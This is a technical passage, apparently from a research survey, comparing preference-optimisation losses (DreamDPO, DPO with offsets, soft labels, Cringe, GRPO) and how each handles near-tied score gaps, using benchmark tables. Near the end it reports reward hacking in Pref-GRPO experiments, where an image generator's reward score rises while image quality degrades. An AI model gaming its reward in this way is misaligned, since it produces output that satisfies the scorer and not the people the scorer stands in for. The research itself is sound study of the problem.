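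DreamDPO attributes the extra detail to hard cases, because a smaller threshold lets the loss push away lose samples that score almost as well as the winners. If $\sigma_v$ were around 0.002, though, the run with a threshold of 0.01 would have practically no push, while the run at 0.001 would push on 72 per cent of pairs. The improvement could then come from using the push at all, and it would be hard to tell whether the closer pairs in particular helped.

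The failure at $\tau = 0$ also has more than one possible explanation. At that threshold every pair gets the push, including exact ties, because no gap is smaller than zero. If near ties cause the trouble, removing the push from them should fix it. But the push also cancels the shared pull, on clear wins as well as near ties. A non-zero threshold restores that pull on some updates, and the picture might improve just as much if those updates were chosen at random.

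The toy runs give weak evidence about how often near ties occur. If only a few per cent of pairs had gaps below 0.001, it would be odd for those pairs alone to make the difference between a detailed picture and a chaotic one. So either near ties were common in these runs, or a small amount of ordinary score distillation has a large effect. Either result would be surprising at a very high guidance scale, because by the earlier arithmetic the push would be only a small part of the gradient. It would help to know the guidance scale used in the toy runs.

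A second comparison varied how DreamDPO makes its pairs. The default adds two different noise draws at the same timestep, while the alternative adds the same draw at two different timesteps. The default gave better pictures, and Zhou and colleagues suggest that samples from different timesteps are too easy to tell apart to be useful. Another possible explanation is that the ranking mostly reflects the timestep. An estimate made from a noisier image is usually blurrier, so the preference model may choose the estimate from the less noisy image nearly every time, whatever the picture shows. Even a wide score gap would then give little information about how to improve the mug.

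### The results on 110 prompts

Zhou and colleagues compared the full method with 13 others on the 110 prompts of GPTEval3D, a text-to-3D benchmark. The most relevant is MVDream, which trains 3D scenes by score distillation from a diffusion model that produces consistent views of an object from several sides. DreamDPO uses the same diffusion model.

The DreamDPO evaluation used ImageReward scores, averaged over 120 renderings of each object, and Elo ratings. For the Elo ratings, GPT-4V, a vision-language model, compared objects from different methods, and the benchmark converted its choices into ratings. Elo is the rating system used in chess, and a lead of $d$ points corresponds to an expected win rate of $1/(1 + 10^{-d/400})$.

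| Measure | DreamDPO | MVDream | Expected win rate of DreamDPO over MVDream |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | −0.35 | −0.58 | |
| Text alignment | 1298.9 | 1270.5 | 54% |
| 3D plausibility | 1171.9 | 1147.5 | 54% |
| Texture-geometry coherence | 1276.4 | 1250.6 | 54% |
| Geometry details | 1373.2 | 1324.9 | 57% |
| Texture details | 1296.9 | 1255.5 | 56% |
| Overall | 1203.1 | 1097.7 | 65% |

DreamDPO came first on every measure. Latent-NeRF, an older method, was second overall with 1178.7, and the 24.4-point overall improvement that Zhou and colleagues report is DreamDPO's lead over it. The lead over MVDream is 105.4 points, more than twice the largest lead on any single criterion.

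Some of the smaller leads could be due to chance. If DreamDPO's overall rating came from 110 comparisons spread evenly over the 13 baselines, its standard error would be about 40 points, and only the overall lead over MVDream would look reliable. If DreamDPO was compared with every baseline on every prompt, for 1,430 comparisons, the standard error would be about 11 points, and most of the leads would probably be reliable. Both estimates treat comparisons as independent and ignore errors in the baselines' ratings, which Zhou and colleagues kept fixed at the values from an earlier tournament.

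The fixed ratings also make the comparison with MVDream less controlled, even though both methods use the same diffusion model. Zhou and colleagues trained their scenes without a shading technique because of memory limits, and the older MVDream results may have used different settings. Such differences could account for part of DreamDPO's lead.

DreamDPO trained against HPSv2, so a gain on ImageReward is less likely than a gain on HPSv2 to come from exploiting the training scorer's quirks, though the two scorers may share some. On the Bradley-Terry scale with the temperature at one, a lead of 0.23 means that people would prefer the higher-scoring object about 56 per cent of the time. That improvement is modest for the average prompt but probably real, because with 110 prompts it would exceed two standard errors unless the difference between the methods varied across prompts with a standard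 deviation above 1.2.

Nothing in this table isolates the effect of the threshold. DreamDPO differs from ordinary MVDream training in four ways: it draws two noises and favours the better-scoring one, pushes away the other, leaves out that push when the score gap is below the threshold, and uses more computation per update. Zhou and colleagues also show successful examples with Stable Diffusion 2.1 instead of MVDream, ImageReward instead of HPSv2, and animated heads instead of objects. These suggest that the method can work in several settings, but they all use the complete method, so they don't isolate the threshold's effect either.

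### Tests by competitors

Leng and colleagues reran DreamDPO in 2026 while testing their own method. They used the same software and training settings for every method within each comparison, so their MVDream baseline is closer to a proper control than the fixed tournament ratings. Some of their tests used the 40 prompts on which MVDream had the lowest PickScore, another learned measure of human preference.

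| Measure | MVDream | DreamDPO | Leng and colleagues' preference term alone | Their full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPSv2.1 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.23 |
| ImageReward | −0.63 | −0.70 | −0.60 | −0.25 |
| PickScore | 19.22 | 19.15 | 19.28 | 19.99 |
| MPS | 8.39 | 8.58 | 8.51 | 10.12 |
| Updates per second | 2.92 | 1.45 | 1.45 | 1.19 |

DreamDPO scored below MVDream on three of the four quality measures and above it only on MPS, the Multi-dimensional Preference Score. It scored lower even on HPSv2.1, the preference model that ranked its pairs in these runs, so it failed to raise the score it was training on.

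The choice of prompts should have helped DreamDPO. When researchers select prompts because one method did badly on them, part of the bad result is usually bad luck, so a fresh run of almost any method will tend to look better. DreamDPO's PickScore was still slightly lower than MVDream's.

The differences are small, however. An ImageReward difference of 0.07 over 40 prompts would exceed two standard errors only if the standard deviation of the difference between the methods across prompts were below about 0.22, which is unlikely for scores that vary so widely. The HPSv2.1 figures differ by one unit in the last digit. DreamDPO seems to have made no clear difference on these prompts, and it took twice as long. At the speeds in the table, 10,000 updates take 1.9 hours for DreamDPO and 57 minutes for MVDream.

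Two larger or harder tests in the same paper had mixed results. On 200 prompts, DreamDPO's PickScore was again slightly lower than MVDream's, at 20.48 against 20.55. In a two-stage process that produces sharper objects from the same 40 prompts, DreamDPO scored slightly higher than the baseline, a newer form of score distillation, on ImageReward, PickScore and MPS, but lower on aesthetics, at 5.40 against 5.63. Its largest gain was in text alignment, scored from a vision-language model's answers to questions about the objects, at 76.18 against 71.84. The baseline also has a score of exactly 71.84 in a different, three-stage test, so one of those figures may be a copying error.

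Leng and colleagues call DreamDPO unstable and say it harms fidelity, but they were promoting a rival method, and the choice of HPSv2.1 may have put DreamDPO at a disadvantage. Version 2.1 has a score range nearly four times as wide. If score gaps grew in proportion and their runs kept the threshold at 0.001, far fewer pairs would fall below it. In the middle row of the earlier table, the share of pairs without a push would drop from 28 to 7 per cent. Their DreamDPO would then be closer to the version without a threshold, which Zhou and colleagues themselves found unstable.

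Their results also raise a doubt about the wider approach. The preference term in their method ranks two noise draws, much as DreamDPO does, and by itself it improved only slightly on MVDream. Most of the full method's gain came from a second component, which differentiates through the reward model to adjust a text input describing what the picture should avoid. Ranking two noisy versions of one rendering may provide little information about what people prefer, however the loss treats near ties.

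Other competing methods also use DreamDPO as a baseline. *DreamCS* (2025) applies DreamDPO to the first stage of Magic3D, an older text-to-3D method, and measures how well the shapes match the 110 GPTEval3D prompts. DreamDPO scored 2.56, while DreamCS, combined with another reward model and applied to DreamFusion, scored 3.22. The starting methods differ, and the measure favours DreamCS because it is a retrained version of the reward model that DreamCS optimises. *Vision-Language Models as Differentiable Semantic and Spatial Rewards for Text-to-3D Generation* (2025) also reports better results than DreamDPO on GPTEval3D, with the smaller GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Both papers compare complete methods, so their results help rank DreamDPO among text-to-3D systems but don't show whether its threshold helps.

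### Experiments that would isolate the threshold

A convincing test would change one part of the method at a time, keep the prompts and guidance scale fixed, and repeat each run with several random seeds. Five runs would cover most of the open questions.

| Run to compare with full DreamDPO | What the comparison would measure |
|---|---|
| Push on every pair, in 3D | The benefit of having a threshold |
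| No push on any pair | The benefit of the push |
| No push on randomly chosen updates, equally often | Whether it matters that the unpushed pairs are near ties |
| Winner chosen at random | The contribution of the preference model |
| MVDream with twice as many updates | The effect of extra computation |

*RewardSDS* (2025) gives some reason to expect the run without any push to do well. Its method uses a reward model to weight different noise draws during score distillation. With MVDream as the diffusion model, it beat ordinary score distillation on every reported measure for two types of 3D scene. The tests used only 30 prompts for one type and 22 for the other, but they included human ratings of realism and prompt match. Favouring better-scoring noise can evidently help without a rule that switches the push on and off, so much of DreamDPO's lead over MVDream may come from its choice of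 noise.

The third run is the most direct test of the explanation based on near ties. If random switching worked as well as the full method, the benefit would come from mixing in ordinary score distillation, and the score gap would be irrelevant. This run requires knowing how often the full method leaves out the push. DreamDPO already computes the score gap at every update, so recording it with the timestep would take almost no extra work.

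## Which other losses respond to a small gap?

DreamDPO uses the score gap only to switch the push on or off. Several other losses depend on the size of the gap across its whole range. Others don't use the gap and instead weaken the push on every pair, which can also protect near ties. Most of these losses come from work on language models.

Below, $\Delta$ is the score gap and $m$ is the implicit margin. The weights leave out the constant $\beta$. Unless the text gives another value of $m$, they are for the first training step, where $m = 0$ and DPO gives every pair a weight of 0.5.

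### Scaling the whole update

The simplest change is to multiply each pair's weight by its score gap. *GapPO*, by Chang, Sun and colleagues, gives the example of one pair of responses scored 4.8 and 1.2 and another scored 3.2 and 2.9. The gaps are 3.6 and 0.3, so the clear win counts 12 times as much as the close pair. As the gap goes to zero, the whole update disappears, including the pull.

The noise model used earlier for DreamDPO gives some support for this choice. In that model, the useful part of a step that combines pull and push is proportional to the gap, while the noise is the same for every gap. Weights proportional to the gap therefore maximise the ratio of useful movement to noise. If scores are normally distributed and only weakly correlated with the steps, a run with these weights needs about 64 per cent as many updates as an equally weighted run to reach the same ratio.

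A smaller weight slows the margin's growth but doesn't stop it. Suppose both pairs start with $m = 0$, their margins grow in proportion to their weights, and each pair's weight is DPO's usual $\sigma(-m)$ multiplied by its score gap. By the time the clear pair's margin reaches 3.6, the close pair's margin is about 1.1, nearly four times its score gap of 0.3. Plain DPO would have raised both margins to 3.6, so the weighting helps, but the generator still learns too strong a preference between two similar responses.

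Chang and colleagues trained three language models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, on scored chat responses. They report that GapPO ranked held-out pairs more accurately than SimPO and three other losses. The baselines in their abstract don't include DPO. Ranking accuracy measures whether the generator's implicit reward agrees with the scores, not whether the generator writes better responses.

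Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset*, put the gap inside the logistic function:

$$-\log \sigma\big(m - \alpha f(\Delta)\big).$$

The constant $\alpha$ sets the strength of the offset, and $f$ is an increasing function. Unlike SimPO's target margin, this offset varies from pair to pair. The effect on near ties depends on $f$. The table gives the weight on the first step with $\alpha = 1$.

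| Score gap | Weight when the offset is the gap | Weight when the offset is the log of the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.502 | 0.010 |
| 0.5 | 0.622 | 0.333 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.667 |

When the offset is the gap itself, DPO's treatment of near ties doesn't change, and clear wins get more weight. When the offset is the logarithm of the gap, it is negative for gaps below 1, which reduces the weight on close pairs to $\Delta/(1+\Delta)$. The logarithmic version is therefore sensitive to the units of the scores. Multiplying every score by 100 would turn a gap of 0.01 into a gap of 1, which gets DPO's full weight.

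Amini and colleagues used the logarithm in their main experiments. In one, they trained GPT-2 to write positive film reviews, using scores based on a sentiment classifier. Negative reviews score between 0 and 0.5, and positive ones between 1.5 and 2. Two reviews with the same sentiment therefore differ by at most 0.5 and start with a weight of at most 0.33, while two with opposite sentiments start with a weight of at least 0.5. As a result, the model learns mostly from pairs with opposite sentiments.

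They repeated the training with many values of $\beta$ and looked for the best trade-offs, meaning results that no other run beat on both sentiment and closeness to the original model. With 5,000, 7,500 and 10,000 training pairs, the offset method produced 100, 66 and 100 per cent of these. On a second task, reducing toxic text, it cut toxicity almost in half with 8,000 or 9,000 pairs, while DPO had hardly any effect. With 10,000 pairs, DPO nearly matched it.

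The third task, summarising Reddit posts, provides less evidence about near ties. The scores were human ratings on a seven-point scale. If those ratings are whole numbers, the smallest gap between unequal summaries is 1, where the log offset is zero and the loss is ordinary DPO, so the method could only strengthen the training signal from clearer wins. Its win rates against DPO, with GPT-4 as the judge, were 51, 50, 62, 48 and 57 per cent at five sampling temperatures. Each figure comes from 100 prompts and has a standard error of about 5 points, so only the 62 is clearly different from 50.

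Amini and colleagues also compared offset functions on the film reviews. All of them did better than DPO overall. The logarithm reached a reward of about 0.8 at a KL divergence of 0.4 from the original model, while the unscaled gap needed a divergence of about 1 to reach the same reward. This result fits the idea that near ties should count for less, but the logarithm also gives the clearest wins a much smaller offset (0.69 instead of 2, for a gap of 2), so either change could explain the improvement.

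### Giving each pair a margin to aim for

A soft label tells the generator how far apart two samples should be. Kim, Seo and colleagues (2024), in *Margin Matching Preference Optimization*, convert the score gap into a probability, $p = \sigma(k\Delta)$, where $k$ is a constant that the developer tunes. The loss is

$$-\,p \log \sigma(m) - (1-p)\log \sigma(-m),$$

and the weight on both pull and push is $p - \sigma(m)$. This is the same expression as DPO's average gradient under human labels that vary from person to person. A learned preference model removes that variation by always picking the same winner, and the soft label puts it back.

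With $k = 1$, the pair of full coffee mugs, whose scores differ by 0.01, starts with a weight of 0.0025. The pair with one full mug and one empty mug, whose scores differ by 2, starts with a weight of 0.381. Training stops separating a pair when its margin $m$ reaches $k\Delta$. If the margin goes past that point, the weight turns negative and training brings the two samples back together. GapPO and the offset loss don't have this stopping point.

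The constant $k$ strongly affects the probability assigned to a given gap. Among the values that Kim and colleagues plot, $k = 0.5$ turns a gap of 1 into a probability of 0.62, while $k = 4.4$ turns it into 0.988, which is nearly a hard label. They chose $k$ by accuracy on validation data.

Their experiments compare soft labels with DPO on two datasets. In UltraFeedback, GPT-4 rated each response from 1 to 10. In SHP, the scores come from Reddit votes, and the researchers sampled evenly across score differences so that close pairs were well represented. They evaluated the trained models on MT-bench, a chat benchmark scored out of 10.

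| Model and training data | Before preference training | DPO | Soft labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B, UltraFeedback | 4.73 | 6.09 | 6.10 |
| Gemma 2B, SHP | 4.73 | 5.13 | 5.57 |
| Gemma 7B, UltraFeedback | 6.84 | 7.40 | 7.53 |
| Gemma 7B, SHP | 6.84 | 6.49 | 7.23 |

The gains are small on UltraFeedback and larger on SHP, where DPO made the 7B model worse. Kim and colleagues suggest that noise in human preferences explains the difference. This is consistent with hard labels on doubtful pairs causing the harm, though the two datasets also differ in other ways.

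On RewardBench, which tests whether a model ranks pairs of responses correctly, soft labels raised the 7B model's average from 73.0 to 75.6. Its safety score fell from 73.7 to 71.1.

A finite target alone isn't enough. IPO, a variant of DPO, aims for the same margin on every pair, whatever the score gap. When Kim and colleagues trained the 7B model with IPO on UltraFeedback, it scored 6.50 on MT-bench, lower than both the DPO-trained model and the model they started from.

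#### Ties as a third outcome

Bradley-Terry has no outcome for "equally good". Rao and Kupper in 1967, and Davidson in 1970, extended it to contests that can end in a draw. Either model can replace Bradley-Terry in the derivation of DPO. In Rao and Kupper's version, a constant $\nu > 1$ sets how common ties are, and the probabilities are

$$P(\text{win}) = \frac{1}{1 + \nu e^{-m}}, \qquad P(\text{tie}) = \frac{\nu^2 - 1}{(1 + \nu e^{-m})(1 + \nu e^{m})}.$$

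A pair with a clear winner uses $-\log P(\text{win})$, which is the DPO loss with a constant offset of $\log \nu$. A tied pair uses $-\log P(\text{tie})$, and its weight on the pull and push is $\sigma(\log\nu - m) - \sigma(\log\nu + m)$. This weight is zero at $m = 0$. With $\nu = 3$, which gives equal samples a 50% chance of a tie, the weight at $m = 1$ is −0.37. The negative weight means that if training on other pairs has driven two tied samples apart, the loss moves them back together.

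Davidson's model uses a different formula for the tie:

$$P(\text{tie}) = \frac{2\nu}{e^{m/2} + e^{-m/2} + 2\nu},$$

with any $\nu > 0$. This probability also peaks at $m = 0$, so the two models treat a tied pair in much the same way.

Both require each pair to be marked as a tie or not. Human labelers can do this, but a preference model almost never gives two samples exactly equal scores. A developer would have to call a pair tied when the gap falls below a threshold, which brings back the abrupt switch. In the Rao-Kupper example, the starting weight would jump from 0 to 0.75 at the threshold.

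#### A target for each sample

Wang and colleagues set their finite targets on single images instead of on the difference between two. Their loss takes a list of $N$ images for one prompt and turns the scores into weights:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{r_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{r_j/T}}, \qquad w_i = p_i - \frac{1}{N}.$$

Here $r_i$ is an image's score and $T$ is a temperature. Let $s_i$ be the reference model's denoising error on image $i$ minus the current network's error, so that a positive value means improvement. The loss is

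$$-\sum_i w_i s_i + \frac{\lambda}{N}\sum_i s_i^2,$$

and setting its derivative to zero gives a target of $s_i^* = N w_i / (2\lambda)$. A larger $\lambda$ keeps the network closer to the reference.

For a list of two images, the winner's weight is $\sigma(\Delta/T) - \tfrac{1}{2}$ and the loser's is its negative. Soft labels with $k = 1/T$ would give the same starting weights. At an exact tie, both targets are zero. If the network gets worse at both images by the same amount, the margin between them stays the same, so the DPO and soft-label losses don't change, but the squared terms in this loss bring both errors back down.

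The loss did well against older methods. On one standard set of prompts, Stable Diffusion 1.5 trained with it had an average ImageReward score of 0.81, against 0.35 for a published Diffusion-DPO model. With the larger SDXL generator, the scores were closer, at 1.10 and 1.07. However, the models differed in their training labels as well as their loss. Wang and colleagues rescored the training images with PickScore, while Diffusion-DPO learned from the original human choices.

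They also tested directly whether the sizes of the gaps matter, by removing that information from their own loss.

| What the loss knows about the scores | ImageReward |
|---|---|
| Full scores | 0.811 |
| Only which image is best | 0.780 |
| Only the order, with equal spacing | 0.579 |

Most of the benefit comes from knowing the best image, and full scores add a little. The complete order did worse than the winner alone, although it contains more information. Equal spacing puts the same distance between two nearly tied images as between a good one and a bad one, and these false gaps may have hurt the results. The replacement scores also had a different range, which would change the effect of the temperature and may also explain part of the result.

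### Weakening the push on every pair

A developer may have only a record of which sample won, without scores. In that case, several losses can protect the win sample based on how the training update affects it.

These losses are easy to compare on the two-weight network from the discussion of gradient entanglement. The win sample's gradient was $(1, 0)$ and the lose sample's was $(1.2, 0.3)$. Giving equal weight to raising the win sample's log-likelihood and lowering the lose sample's reduced both, by 0.2 and 0.33 respectively per unit of step size.

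Chen and colleagues propose *reward calibration*, which weights the pull and push in inverse proportion to the lengths of their gradients. In the example, the lose sample's gradient is 1.24 times as long, so the push gets 0.81 times the weight of the pull. The win sample then rises by 0.03, instead of falling as it does under DPO, and the lose sample falls by 0.04. The margin grows about half as fast as under DPO.

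Computing both lengths exactly for every pair would be slow and noisy, so Chen and colleagues use only the last layer's gradients and average the ratios over many steps. The correction therefore suits the typical pair in recent training, but both responses in an unusually similar pair can still lose likelihood.

Their largest reported gains call for some caution. On Mistral-7B, calibration raised DPO's average over six benchmarks from 24.26 to 36.44, and raised that of DDRO, another preference loss, from 16.53 to 36.34. The other five losses changed by between −0.05 and +0.39 points. Before calibration, the DPO and DDRO models had identical scores to two decimal places on three of the benchmarks, and two of those scores were close to chance. The DDRO model also scored zero on grade-school maths, as expected of a collapsed run, but the DPO model scored 37.60, as well as any run that had not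 collapsed. The DPO row may contain a copying error, in which case most of its 12-point gain would disappear.

The results on other models are more modest and more believable. Calibrated DPO gained about half a point on Qwen2.5-7B. On Pythia-2.8B, a judge preferred it, apparently over the uncalibrated version, in about 71 per cent of open-ended comparisons.

Diffusion-SDPO uses similar reasoning for image generators. It shrinks the lose sample's gradient just enough that, to a first approximation, the network's error on the win sample doesn't rise. In the two-weight example, the largest safe push is $\|a\|^2/(a \cdot b) = 0.83$ times the pull, where $a$ and $b$ are the win and lose gradients. At that strength, the win sample stays level and the lose sample falls by 0.075.

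DPO-Positive waits until the win sample has lost likelihood and then penalises the loss. Pal and colleagues, whose work on edit distance came up earlier, introduced it in 2024. The formula subtracts a penalty from the implicit margin:

$$-\log \sigma\!\left( m - \beta\lambda \max\!\left(0,\ \log \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(x_{\text{win}} \mid y)}{\pi(x_{\text{win}} \mid y)}\right) \right).$$

While the win sample is at least as likely as it was under the reference, the penalty is zero and the loss is plain DPO. Once the win sample becomes less likely than that, the pull gets $1 + \lambda$ times the weight of the push. With $\lambda = 5$, the step in the example becomes $6a - b$, and the likelihoods of both samples rise, the loser's slightly more than the winner's. The penalty switches off when the winner returns to its reference likelihood. For two very similar samples, the winner would tend to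 hover around that likelihood.

None of these corrections responds to the score gap. They help when two samples have similar gradients, which is a common reason for a near tie. They don't help with the red and blue mugs, because when two equally good samples have quite different gradients, the push lowers the loser without hurting the winner, and each of these losses would allow it.

#### A gate that closes when the margin is wide

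The Pairwise Cringe loss switches its update off gradually, as DreamDPO's threshold might have done, but it looks at the generator's own likelihoods. Xu, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Some things are more CRINGE than others*, multiply the loss for each pair by

$$\sigma\!\left(\frac{b - M}{T}\right), \qquad M = \log \pi(x_{\text{win}} \mid y) - \log \pi(x_{\text{lose}} \mid y).$$

The constant $b$ sets the margin at which the gate is half closed, and $T$ sets how gradually it closes. With $b = 5$ and $T = 10$, the gate value is 0.62 for a pair whose two responses are equally likely and 0.01 for a pair with a margin of 50.

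The gate stays open on pairs that the generator hasn't yet separated, even when the preference model gives both samples nearly the same score, so a near tie gets at least half of the full update until its margin passes $b$. DreamDPO's rule instead removes the push from such a pair while its score gap is small.

The loss also changes where the probability taken from the lose response goes. For each token in that response, it samples an alternative from the generator's top predictions and makes the lose token less likely relative to that alternative. The probability therefore moves to tokens that were already likely under the generator. In plain DPO it can move to any other token, which is how "Yes" became more likely when training was supposed to promote "No".

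Xu and colleagues tested the loss on AlpacaFarm, a benchmark for following instructions. They measured win rates against a fixed older model and averaged them over three training runs.

| Loss | One round of training | Two rounds |
|---|---|---|
| No gate | 45.9% | 47.7% |
| Abrupt gate | 47.8% | 49.9% |
| Gradual gate | 52.0% | 54.7% |
| DPO | 50.2% | 53.6% |

Xu and colleagues' headline comparison is between their two-round result of 54.7 and DPO's one-round result of 50.2. With equal rounds, their method leads DPO by 1.8 points after one round and 1.1 after two, which is about the standard error of a single win rate on the 805 test prompts. The gradual gate leads the abrupt one by more, at 4.2 and 4.8 points. This is a reason to try a gradual switch in DreamDPO, which also uses an abrupt one. The evidence is indirect, because Xu and colleagues' gate depends on likelihoods and turns off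 the pull toward the winner as well as the push away from the loser.

### Keeping the pull and adding a preference direction

Preference Score Distillation, the text-to-3D method by Leng and colleagues, has the closest loss to DreamDPO's. It starts with ordinary score distillation on the win sample and adds a third term:

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[ \Big( \big(\epsilon_\phi(x_t^{\text{win}}; \varnothing, t) - \epsilon^{\text{win}}\big) + s\,\delta_{\text{prompt}} + \beta_r\, \delta_{\text{pref}} \Big) \frac{\partial x}{\partial \theta} \right].$$

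Here $s$ is the guidance scale and $\delta_{\text{prompt}}$ is the win sample's prompt response. The preference direction $\delta_{\text{pref}}$ is the guided noise prediction for the win sample minus the one for the lose sample. Its weight is

$$\beta_r = s\, \frac{\|\delta_{\text{prompt}}\|}{\|\delta_{\text{pref}}\|}\, \sigma(-\Delta).$$

The fraction rescales the preference direction to the length of the amplified prompt response, and $\sigma(-\Delta)$ then shortens it. The factor $\sigma(-\Delta)$ is largest at a tie, where it equals 0.5, and falls to 0.12 at a gap of 2. This rule therefore gives the strongest push to near ties, where DreamDPO removes it.

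The factor comes from the Bradley-Terry formula. Leng and colleagues look for the change to a noisy picture that would most increase $\log \sigma(\Delta)$, the log-probability that people prefer the win sample. Its derivative contains $1 - \sigma(\Delta) = \sigma(-\Delta)$. DPO's weight $\sigma(-m)$ arises in the same way. The weight makes sense in DPO because $m$ measures what the generator has learned so far and can be negative when the generator has a pair in the wrong order.

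Leng and colleagues likewise interpret their factor as a measure of how badly the implicit reward ranks the pair. But their algorithm computes the factor from the preference model's scores after using those same scores to choose the winner. The gap therefore can't be negative, so the factor never exceeds 0.5 and can't be used to detect a misranked pair.

With the default scorer, HPSv2.1, the factor hardly varies. Average scores on the public leaderboard run from about 0.15 to 0.31, and even a gap as wide as that whole range gives a factor of 0.46. Unless the code rescales the scores first, every pair therefore gets a weight between 0.46 and 0.5. With a scorer such as ImageReward, where gaps of 1 or 2 can occur, near ties would get several times the weight of clear wins.

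The method may still be stable because score distillation supplies the pull separately, so the pull doesn't cancel as it does in DreamDPO's starting gradient. The preference term is at most half as long as the amplified prompt response, so at least half of that response would remain even if the two pointed in opposite directions.

Suppose every pair is a near tie and the preference direction is random. Over 100 updates, a prompt response of length 1, always in the same direction, moves the rendering by 100 in total. The random terms, each of length 0.5, add up to about 5.

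The preference direction $\delta_{\text{pref}}$ may be mostly random even when the ranking is sound, because it doesn't subtract the added noise from each prediction as DreamDPO's starting gradient does. If the two clean estimates are identical, DreamDPO's starting step is zero, but $\delta_{\text{pref}}$ equals the difference between the two noise draws, which is unrelated to quality. The method then rescales this random difference to half the length of the amplified prompt response.

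This could be one reason the preference term alone barely improved on MVDream in the earlier tests. It did better on 2D images. In an experiment with Stable Diffusion 1.5, adding the term raised the average ImageReward score from 0.04 to 0.22 and the MPS score from 9.51 to 10.30. An ordinary sampler, without this experiment's optimisation, also reached 0.22 on ImageReward and had the best PickScore, so part of the gain only made up for a loss caused by the optimisation.

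The full method adds the reward-trained negative prompt. On 200 prompts, it scored 0.12 on ImageReward and 10.26 on MPS, compared with −0.28 and 9.00 for DreamDPO. Text alignment was almost the same, at 75.70 and 75.68. About two dozen people compared videos of the objects and preferred those from the full method. These results don't show much about how to treat near ties, because most of the improvement came from the negative prompt in tests that separated its effect from that of the near-tie treatment.

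### Two pairs under each loss

The table shows the coffee mug example under the main designs at the first training step. The near tie has a score gap of 0.01, and the clear win has a gap of 2.

| Loss | Near tie: pull | Near tie: push | Clear win: pull | Clear win: push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Piecewise loss | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Gap weighting | 0.005 | 0.005 | 1 | 1 |
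| Log offset | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Soft labels | 0.0025 | 0.0025 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| Preference Score Distillation | 1.50 | 0.50 | 1.12 | 0.12 |

The values in the piecewise row are for a threshold between the two gaps. Gap weighting multiplies DPO's weight by the gap, and soft labels use $k = 1$. The values in the last row hold if the preference direction already has the same length as the amplified prompt response. Only the proportions within a row matter, because the learning rate can scale the whole row.

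Only the piecewise loss and Preference Score Distillation still make a strong update on a near tie. Both are used to build a 3D scene from scratch, and these updates make the scene look like the prompt. A language model loses very little by skipping a near tie, since it could already write both responses. If DreamDPO multiplied its whole update by the score gap, a run with many near ties would make hardly any progress on the object.

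Few of these designs have been compared in a controlled test. Amini and colleagues, Kim and colleagues, and Xu and colleagues each compared their loss with DPO on the same data. Chen and colleagues compared each loss with and without calibration. Leng and colleagues ran DreamDPO and their own method in the same software. The works discussed here don't compare gap weighting, offsets and soft labels with one another, although GapPO and margin matching both used UltraFeedback. They also don't include tests of any of those losses in text-to-3D.

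An untested combination that would be easy to build is to keep score distillation on the win sample, as Leng and colleagues do, and weight the win-minus-lose direction by $\sigma(k\Delta) - \tfrac{1}{2}$, as soft labels would. With HPSv2 scores and $k = 100$, the weight would rise smoothly from 0.025 at a gap of 0.001 to 0.38 at a gap of 0.02.

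## What happens to small gaps when a whole group of samples is scored?

Group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO) starts from the actual scores, not just their order, but then rescales them in a way that can make a near tie look like a clear win.

For each prompt, the generator produces a group of $G$ samples and a reward model scores them all. GRPO turns each score $r_i$ into an *advantage*:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}.$$

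The update makes samples with positive advantages more likely and samples with negative advantages less likely, in proportion to the size of the advantage. To keep training stable, the method caps how far each update can change the probabilities and adds a KL penalty, but neither the cap nor the penalty depends on how close the scores were.

### Different gaps, same advantages

Suppose four pictures of a coffee mug score 0.6, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.4. Their mean is 0.5 and their standard deviation is 0.0707. Dividing each score's distance from the mean by the standard deviation gives advantages of about +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. Four other pictures score 0.501, 0.500, 0.500 and 0.499. Their distances from the mean and their standard deviation are both a hundred times smaller, so their advantages are the same.

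With two samples, the advantages are always +1 and −1. GRPO then uses only the ranking, as DPO does.

The squared advantages average exactly one for any group size, unless all the scores are equal. Suppose the reward model's errors have a standard deviation of 0.005. In a large group whose true scores have a standard deviation of 0.02, about 94 per cent of the variation in the advantages reflects real differences in quality. If the true scores' standard deviation is only 0.001, the share falls to about 4 per cent, but the advantages are just as large.

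### Pref-GRPO and "illusory advantage"

In *PREF-GRPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) call this effect *illusory advantage* and blame it for *reward hacking*, in which the reward model's score keeps rising while the pictures get worse. When they trained FLUX.1-dev, an open image generator, on HPSv2 scores, the colours became oversaturated from about step 160 while the score was still climbing. Training on scores from UnifiedReward, a vision-language reward model, made the pictures darker.

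Their method, Pref-GRPO, replaces the scores with win rates. A second model, UnifiedReward-Think, compares every pair of pictures in the group, and each picture's reward is the share of its comparisons that it wins. They used groups of eight, so each prompt needs 28 comparisons instead of eight scores. All eight pictures start from the same initial noise and differ only through noise added during generation, so near ties are probably common.

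Wang and colleagues trained on 5,000 prompts and tested on the 600 prompts of their own benchmark, UniGenBench, which uses the vision-language model Gemini 2.5 Pro to check whether each picture meets specific requirements. In a later validation, Gemini's verdicts matched those of the majority of five human annotators on 83 per cent of 400 checks. GenEval is an older test of whether pictures show the right objects, colours and positions.

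| Reward used in training | UniGenBench | GenEval | ImageReward | Aesthetic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original FLUX.1-dev) | 61.30 | 62.92 | 1.27 | 6.13 |
| HPSv2 scores | 58.77 | 59.31 | 1.34 | 6.20 |
| HPSv2 and CLIP scores | 61.81 | 64.85 | 1.30 | 6.25 |
| UnifiedReward scores | 63.62 | 67.28 | 1.38 | 6.31 |
| Win rates from UnifiedReward scores | 64.32 | 68.13 | 1.39 | 6.35 |
| Pref-GRPO | 69.46 | 70.53 | 1.44 | 6.52 |

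Pref-GRPO did best on every measure. Its largest gains over training on UnifiedReward scores were in text rendering, from 34.44 to 47.13, and on prompts that need logical reasoning, from 32.05 to 44.09. Training on HPSv2 raised ImageReward and the aesthetic score but made the generator worse at following prompts.

### Does amplification explain the hacking?

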